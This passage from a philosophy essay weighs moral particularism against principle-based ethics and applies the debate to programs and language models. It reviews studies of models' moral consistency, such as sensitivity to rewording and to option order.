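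The reviewer of *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a procedure of this kind. A person lists the features of a situation that strike her as important and tries to ignore any she judges morally irrelevant. She then checks whether she has left anything out, and recalls the principles she has followed in situations with those features. The reviewer suggests that people might sometimes behave much better if they did this. Particularists could accept most of the procedure, since only the last step involves principles.

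### Exceptions in one's own favour

The calculations so far assume that the woman is equally likely to err about any promise. But special pleaders err mainly in cases where they stand to gain, and they usually believe they are being impartial.

Suppose a man judges 100 cases, 20 of which affect his own interests. He errs in 5% of the other 80 and 40% of the 20, so he makes four mistakes among the 80 and eight among the 20, and gets 88 cases right. If he instead followed a simple rule that gives the wrong verdict in 10% of each group, he would get 90 right. He would do better still by using his own judgment in the 80 cases and the rule in the 20, since he would then make four mistakes among the 80 and two among the 20, and get 94 right.

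So the best policy for someone prone to special pleading may be to judge other people's situations case by case but follow rules in his own. He only needs to believe that he is unreliable about himself, not that rules are more accurate in general.

McKeever and Ridge suggest two ways principles could help someone who is tempted to judge in his own favor. He can adopt a principle long before it conflicts with his interests, when he has no motive to bend it. He can also state it publicly, so that adding a convenient exception later will look like a lack of commitment to morality. They take the second idea partly from Robert Nozick and compare it with New Year's resolutions. George Ainslie has gathered evidence that public resolutions help people stop smoking, because their resolve is no longer weakened by the thought that one more cigarette makes no real difference.

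In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy distinguishes special pleading from backsliding, in which a person knows an act is wrong and does it anyway. Principles might strengthen a backslider's resolve, but Dancy thinks there is little evidence that they do. He adds that the backslider has already decided what is right, and may have done so without any principle.

Ainslie's smokers provide some of the evidence that Dancy finds lacking. Many of them are backsliders, who know they should not smoke but do it anyway. But a smoker who tells himself that one cigarette makes no difference is also making excuses, much as a special pleader does, and a resolution seems to help with both the backsliding and the excuses.

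Dancy's remedy for special pleading was to look again at the case. Generalists reply that this is unrealistic given human nature, and someone who wants a particular answer will indeed want it just as much the second time. Asking a person with nothing at stake to judge the case would be more useful, and it requires no principle.

Principles are also open to special pleading, because people can exploit their exceptions. A man who has promised to help a friend move house, but would rather watch football, may persuade himself that the friend pressured him into promising. The exception that raises an honest judge's correct verdicts from 90 to 98 also gives a dishonest judge an excuse, so a cruder rule may be safer for him.

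### Trusting a stranger with the harvest

Brad Hooker's main practical argument for principles is that they let people rely on one another. He asks us to imagine that we could make a deal with one of two farmers, Patty or Gerry. We would help with the farmer's harvest this week, and the farmer would help with ours next month. Without the deal, we could all go bankrupt. No court will enforce it, and neither farmer has to worry about reputation. We know only that both are strongly committed to behaving morally, that Patty is a particularist, and that Gerry believes in duties like Ross's.

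Gerry thinks that breaking a promise always counts against an act, unless the promiser was coerced or deceived into making the promise or promised to do something immoral. Other duties can still outweigh the duty to keep a promise. Gerry would break his promise if he had to save the life or limb of a relative or friend, but not to spend the week working for Oxfam. We cannot say exactly how great the danger would have to be, but we have a fair idea of what might lead him to break it.

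When the time comes, Patty may think her promise gives her no reason to help us. She also thinks any fact could matter, so we cannot list the circumstances in which she might not help. Hooker concludes that we should make the deal with Gerry.

Hooker claims only that if two moral views are otherwise equally plausible, the fact that one of them enables strangers to trust each other counts heavily in its favour. His argument does not depend on Patty's making more moral mistakes than Gerry. He points out that someone who thought breaking a promise was always wrong would be even more reliable than Gerry, although most of us think such a person would sometimes act wrongly.

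Dancy replies that people are "quite capable of judging how to behave case by case" in a way that lets others predict what they will do. This is true of many people. We can often predict that a kind neighbour will help, without attributing any principle to her. Hooker accepts that some of his best friends call themselves particularists and are thoroughly dependable, but he suspects that they do not live by their theory. This explanation is too convenient, because it lets him discount every reliable particularist he meets.

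Hooker's example is also unusual in how little we know about Patty. A particularist can believe that promises nearly always count, and if Patty told us so, we would have much less to worry about. McKeever and Ridge add a difficulty for generalists, who often point out that their principles can include exceptions and need judgment to apply. The more generalists emphasize this flexibility, the less predictable Gerry becomes. They would have to show that people who combine hedged principles with judgment are more predictable than those who use judgment alone.

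Even so, Hooker seems right about dealings between strangers, who have no shared history to rely on. Chappell notes that most people in our society use principles such as "keep your promises" and expect others to comply with them, and stresses how much a complex society depends on such expectations.

A moral realist can accept all of this and deny that it makes Gerry's verdicts more accurate. Hooker thinks that a moral view is less attractive if its general acceptance would have very bad effects, but a realist may answer that the view could still be true. Predictability does affect accuracy in a more limited way, because when other people have planned around someone's keeping a promise, their reliance is itself a reason to keep it. A judge who ignores that reason may reach the wrong verdict.

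Stephen Darwall also argues that people need public principles to hold one another accountable. Particularists can reply that accountability requires only reasons. If Patty stayed at home, we could ask her why, and decide whether her daughter's fever was a good enough reason without first agreeing on a principle about fevers. But we could only do this afterwards, whereas with public principles she would also know in advance what we would hold against her.

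### What changes when a program judges

The comparison of error rates applies to programs as well as people, but several of the other points depend on human weaknesses. A program does not need a resolution to keep it from smoking. One that allocates kidneys has no kidney disease to bias it in its own favour, though it could still favour the hospital that pays for it. A program also does not need crude rules to save time and memory, so it need not accept the simple rule's ten failures.

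A program can also easily judge each case several times. If it errs in 20% of cases and its errors on separate attempts are independent, the majority verdict of five attempts will be wrong in only about 5.8% of cases. That is a lower error rate than the simple rule about promises achieves, and the program uses no rule about promises. But if the program has learned a bias, it will probably make the same mistake all five times, and voting will not help.

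McNaughton's worry about inflexibility applies to a program at least as strongly as to a person. A program that receives only the answers on a form cannot notice that the applicant is bleeding, as even a clerk who applies the form mechanically might.

Hooker's argument about trust also applies to programs, with one qualification. A program can always give the same verdict on the same facts and still be hard to predict, because nobody can tell from thousands of numerical weights what it will do with new facts. People who depend on it need to know roughly what will count for and against them. Its mistakes may also fall repeatedly on the same kind of person. If 50 doctors misjudge patients at random, a patient wrongly refused by one may do better with another, but if they all use the same program, a patient it misjudges will get the same answer everywhere.

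### Choosing who gets a kidney

A transplant surgeon told the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg about being woken at three in the morning with news that a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts and presumably liked some of them more than others. Their paper *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021) proposes a program that uses both general categories and judgments about cases to help with such decisions.

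They have doubts about programming principles into a computer. Ross's duties, for instance, conflict, and the computer would need a way to tell which should prevail. They also reject letting a network find its own categories in a mass of examples, because this takes a great deal of data and the network could not give reasons that people would recognize. Language models, which already learn from vast amounts of text, have made the need for data a less pressing problem. The lack of recognizable reasons still matters to a patient who wants to know why someone else got the kidney.

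Their own method begins by surveying members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators about which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. The researchers then remove overlaps and ambiguities, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the list. In preliminary results, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should count, and the vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed more about criminal records and the number of children or elderly relatives who depend on the patient.

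Participants then choose between pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as one who has waited longer and one who has more years to live. They can also choose to flip a coin, which shows the differences they consider too small to matter. The researchers use machine learning to infer from these choices how each person weighs the features, then test the resulting predictions on new pairs.

Using a list of features is more systematic than judging each patient afresh, but nobody writes down in advance how the features combine. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that people simply add and subtract weights. They agree with particularists that a consideration can count differently in different contexts. Having five children may be a reason to give a patient a kidney, but it may count for less, or not at all, if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. They hope that machine learning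 can capture more of these interactions than people can, though not all of them.

The program is also supposed to predict what people would say if they were informed, unconfused and unbiased. The researchers can reduce bias by hiding a patient's race and details that might reveal it, such as a postal code. They can measure the effects of ignorance by giving participants more information and seeing whether their choices change.

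Confusion is harder to correct. Suppose that a participant gives great weight to a patient's drinking when she sees nine features of each patient, but not when she sees three. The extra features may have confused her, or one of them may have been a good reason to take the drinking more seriously, as holists would expect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it might not be easy to tell confusion from context-dependence. If the researchers treat every such change as confusion, they will remove some of the judgments that particularists most want to keep, and a realist could complain that this made the program tidier but less accurate.

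Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard the verdicts of informed and impartial people as evidence of what is right, but they do not claim that the program would reveal what is right, and they want the surgeon to make the final decision. He would train the program beforehand on his own choices in hundreds of conflicts. When he had to decide at three in the morning, he would make a provisional choice and compare it with the program's. He could be more confident if the two agreed, and if they didn't, he would have a reason to think again and, if there was time, to consult the hospital's ethics committee.

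This arrangement suits both sets of findings about human judgment. A program trained on hundreds of the surgeon's calmer decisions should smooth out some of his inconsistency, although it will keep any bias those decisions share unless the researchers correct it. He can still override the program, and he may know something its features leave out, for example that the patient at the top of the list told him last week she no longer wants a transplant.

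## What tests of language models show about moral consistency

Researchers can test a language model's consistency by giving it the same cases thousands of times, sometimes in different words. They usually report how often its answers conflict. A moral realist can use that rate to calculate a limit on the model's accuracy, as with the judge who reversed her verdicts in 12 of 100 cases.

### From conflict to error

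Suppose a model gives two verdicts on each of n cases, and the two conflict in a share c of the cases. When two verdicts on the same case conflict, at least one is wrong. When they agree, both may be right. So the number of true verdicts is at most

2n(1 − c) + nc

and dividing by the 2n verdicts gives an average accuracy of at most

1 − c/2

A model that gives conflicting answers on 20% of cases is at most 90% accurate. A model that never gives conflicting answers could be right every time or wrong every time, so perfect consistency doesn't show how accurate it is.

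Particularists must accept this limit because it follows from the demands for non-contradiction and like treatment, which they accept, and does not require verdicts to fit any principles. But it applies only when both verdicts concern the same case, with nothing morally relevant changed, and are incompatible. If a doctor may permissibly go to either of two patients, a model that chooses one patient today and the other tomorrow has made no mistake. Many tests use dilemmas of this kind, so a change of choice is not always an error.

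Disagreement between models also limits how accurate they can be on average. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. With extended reasoning off or at its minimum, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed. When five models split four to one, at most 80% of their verdicts can be true, and when they split three to two, at most 60% can be. Their average accuracy on the 21 disputed scenarios was therefore no higher than about 74%. This limit can be calculated without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't show whether the models were right about the 79 scenarios on which they agreed.

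### Steadier without being more accurate

Training can make a model more consistent without making it a better judge. For *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet trained a small Gemma 4 model at Google DeepMind on 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels. The model wrote eight competing arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs and learned from its own preferences. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model judge better.

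Reversing the order of the two options changed the model's choice in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% after. If exactly one option was right in each scenario, the model's highest possible accuracy, averaged over both orders, rose from about 93% to about 97%. But on a separate test of picking the moral of a fable from five options, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Finding the moral of a fable depends partly on reading comprehension, so this result does not show that the model's verdicts on the ambiguous scenarios got worse. Other results also suggest that its new steadiness was superficial. When it read everyday disputes told from each side in turn, it sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training.

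De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also found a simpler way to make the untrained model steadier. With four worked examples in the prompt, its choice changed with the order of the options in only 2.1% of ambiguous scenarios. But a model could avoid all contradiction by calling every case irresolvable, and the examples also raised the number of easy scenarios this model called irresolvable from five to 32 out of 587.

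### Changing the facts or changing the telling

Particularists want a judge's verdicts to change when the relevant facts do. Whether language models manage this depends on what the researchers changed.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which a person can follow or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma and gave them to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas.

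| Variation | Example of what it adds | Does it change the facts? | Average shift among people surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The people in danger are one's own family | Yes | 12.2 points |
| Emotional | A description of terrified screams | Not if the victims were just as terrified before | 10.5 points |
| Consequentialist | A statement that breaking the rule would prevent greater loss of life | Not if the dilemma already implied this | 8.3 points |

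In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models tended to follow the rule. The variations made nearly all the models more likely to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to the consequentialist variation and least to the relational one, while people did the opposite.

Only the relational variation clearly changes a fact that might matter morally, namely whose life is at stake. A holist could say the family tie strengthens the reason to rescue the hostages, and a follower of Ross could say it adds another reason. A strict utilitarian would say it makes no difference. So this shift could be the sensitivity that holism requires, but it is not evidence for holism, because atomists can explain it too.

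The other two variations were meant to change only how the dilemma was described. Hostages are presumably terrified whether or not anyone describes their screams, and the original dilemma already states that killing the leader would save them. If a model changes its verdict anyway, at least one verdict is wrong, assuming only one choice is right. A shift of 10 percentage points would then limit its average accuracy across the two versions to 95%. Even if the vivid description led the model to account for suffering it had missed, much as McDowell thinks a skilful description can help people see what matters, its verdict on the original version would still be wrong.

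Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the gang's van. The shifts mostly went in one direction, so they were not random, but without that comparison it is hard to know how much of each shift came from the content of the new sentence and how much from simply adding a sentence. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning features, though a check with reasoning switched on made only a marginal difference.

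Researchers found that adjusting a small Llama model's internal activity could make its moral judgments more or less sensitive to vivid descriptions and family ties. For a moral realist, vivid descriptions should have no effect on these judgments, but how much family ties should matter depends on what people owe their families.

According to the preprint *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026), people who favour universal principles will see such shifts as errors, while particularists will see them as appropriate sensitivity. In one of its examples, one version describes the people to be laid off as "50 employees", and another describes them as Maria Rodriguez, a single mother of three who has worked there for 12 years, and 49 colleagues.

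The two sides are closer than this suggests. Particularists think that any fact might matter, but they can agree that Maria's name should make no difference, since all 50 employees had names in the first version too. The first version did leave out her three children and her years of service, but a generalist with a principle about need or loyalty can take those facts into account.

The preprint also reports that recommendations from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro varied about as much as those of 300 managers. But the researchers chose the randomness setting for the models' answers after seeing that it produced this match. The models' recommendations varied less than the managers' at a lower setting and more at a higher one.

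### Why a 78% contradiction rate is not a 78% conflict rate

In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum report much higher rates of inconsistency, up to 78%. They tested three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store.

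For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts reflecting each of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. They used Gemini to help translate the models' answers into formal logic, then counted the pairs of answers under the same school that contained conflicting statements.

The 78% figure comes from the dementia scenario under the deontological prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and schools, the researchers' figures add up to 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

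The researchers counted conflicts between statements in the models' answers, not between verdicts, so the formula does not apply directly to the 78% rate. If 78% were the rate of conflict between verdicts, the models' accuracy on that scenario could be no higher than 61%. Llama's answers to the deontological prompts about the dying woman conflicted in all three pairs. Three yes-or-no verdicts on one question can conflict in at most two pairs, because at least two of the verdicts must be the same.

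The prompts also concerned different acts. In one, the question was whether it was morally correct to lie to the dying woman, and in another, whether it was morally correct to tell her the truth. A model could answer yes to both without contradiction if both acts were permissible.

Some of the conflicts may also come from the translation into logic. In a scenario about library funding, Llama called it "morally correct" to give money to small branches and elsewhere said that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable. Nokhiz and colleagues took the first statement to mean that funding the small branches was obligatory, so the second contradicted it. But people often call an act morally correct when they mean only that it is permissible.

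Even a real contradiction may not affect the verdict. The researchers translated two of Llama's answers about the dying woman into a total of 11 statements. If two of these contradicted each other, at least one would be false, but the false one might be a remark about the woman's autonomy that had no bearing on whether her child should lie. The study gives some reason to distrust small models' explanations of their moral views, but it does not show how often their verdicts are wrong.

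### Noticing what matters

Most moral tests, like Guarini's experiments with networks, use cases in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) examines how models do when they have to find those facts themselves.

The study tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each case, the model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and identify any further information it would need. About 590 people, working without an answer key, then compared each model's answers with those of other models and of people with no training in philosophy.

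The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research, which mostly made the relevant features obvious. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying the relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features in these cases, and no model did significantly better.

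Most strikingly, the researchers estimated that people would have preferred Claude's list of features to the lay answer about 53% of the time in the first experiment but only about 41% in the second. The models did as well as lay people at explaining why the features they listed mattered and at drawing conclusions from them.

This supports McDowell's view that noticing what matters is a separate skill, which a judge can lack even when she reasons well about the facts she does notice. It also suggests that a model could give the same wrong verdict every time because it consistently fails to account for the same fact.

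The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The professional philosophers in the second experiment did no better than the lay people, so either philosophical training does not help with this task or the assessors could not tell when it had. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding what matters in a case.

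### Scoring reasons instead of verdicts

Three of these researchers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, have also proposed a different way of testing moral competence. *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral abilities. Of these, 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the views of experts or paid online workers, and only 41% examined consistency.

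They object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no agreed answer to use as a standard. Combining many people's answers does not solve the problem, because different methods give different results. They would instead assess whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it gives adequate reasons for them, whether it treats morally similar cases consistently and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

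A moral realist can accept this proposal and still believe that there are moral truths for the verdicts to match. If people don't agree on a list of right answers, a test of reasons may be the best available evidence of accuracy. It would also catch some errors that a test of verdicts misses, such as reaching the right answer because of an irrelevant fact.

Particularists find it harder to accept the demand for consistency across similar cases, since a single difference can be decisive. If testers decide in advance which cases are similar, they may penalize a model for responding to a difference they missed. They could avoid this by allowing the model's answer to cite a difference, as Dancy would, and then judging whether that difference matters.

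Rewarding good reasons may not be enough to improve verdicts either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded their model for the quality of its arguments, and its judgment did not improve, but they trained only one small model, which scored its own arguments. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to break moral reasoning into steps and compare each step with the work of human experts, which would be a more demanding standard. They also want to know whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict, which none of the 69 papers investigated.

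### Separating sensitivity from noise

To find out whether a model responds to moral facts, researchers need to compare how often its verdict changes when they repeat a case word for word, when they reword it, when they change an irrelevant fact, and when they change a relevant one. For example, if a woman has promised to drive her neighbour to the hospital, researchers could repeat the question, reword it, change the colour of her car, or add that the neighbour threatened her. Particularists and generalists agree that only the threat should matter.

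The table gives invented results for four models, each tested on many promises of this kind. Suppose the threat always reverses the true verdict on whether she must keep her promise.

| Model | Verdict changes on repetition | Verdict changes after rewording | Verdict changes after an irrelevant fact changes | Verdict changes after a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 3% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 35% | 90% |
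| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model A's verdicts change with the threat and little else. Model B's verdicts also change with the threat, but they depend heavily on wording. Model C's answers are mostly random, and a researcher who looked only at the last column might mistake some of that randomness for sensitivity to the threat. Model D is perfectly consistent, but its verdict stays the same whether or not there is a threat. The true verdict changes, so exactly half of Model D's verdicts in the last test are false.

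Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran part of such a test in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, although the underlying conflict was the same. The formula therefore limits the models' average accuracy across the original and retold versions to about 88%.

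The researchers also ran each original post three times, and the three verdicts were not unanimous in 8.3% of cases. They conclude that the effect of small edits was largely within the models' ordinary randomness. This comparison overstates that randomness. When three verdicts split two to one, only one differs from the majority, so individual verdicts on the unedited posts differed from the majority only about 3% of the time. The small edits themselves therefore probably caused some of the changes in verdict.

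The format of the question could matter more than the point of view. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after, 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts changed. When they gave the models the post without instructions and inferred verdicts from the replies, 55.0% changed, partly because about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. Models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across formats.

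Five newer models did better on Madur's test of rewording, each giving the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. But ten pairs are too few to show much. A model that changed its verdict on one pair in five, on average, would still have about a 38% chance of scoring nine or ten.

A larger test gave a worse result. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) placed nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical is leaking. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests it should intervene at once. The researchers described the leak at five levels of severity, from a contained breach to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They wrote five versions of each description and ran each version 100 times.

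Rewording should not change the model's choice. Making the leak worse may change it, but only toward stopping the leak. Particularists would reject this second requirement as a general rule, since they think more of the same thing can sometimes count the other way. In this example, though, it is hard to see how danger to a school could make stopping the leak less important.

None of the nine models met the researchers' conditions in all three jobs. At one level of severity, changing only the wording changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. If only one of the two choices was right, the model with the largest change was right about half the time across the two wordings. Libert and colleagues designed the dilemmas to make both choices defensible, so a realist need not count either as an error. But a model whose choice depends almost entirely on the wording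 is not responding to the danger. Success in one job also did not predict success in another, so a model that handles short written dilemmas consistently may still act inconsistently in a job.
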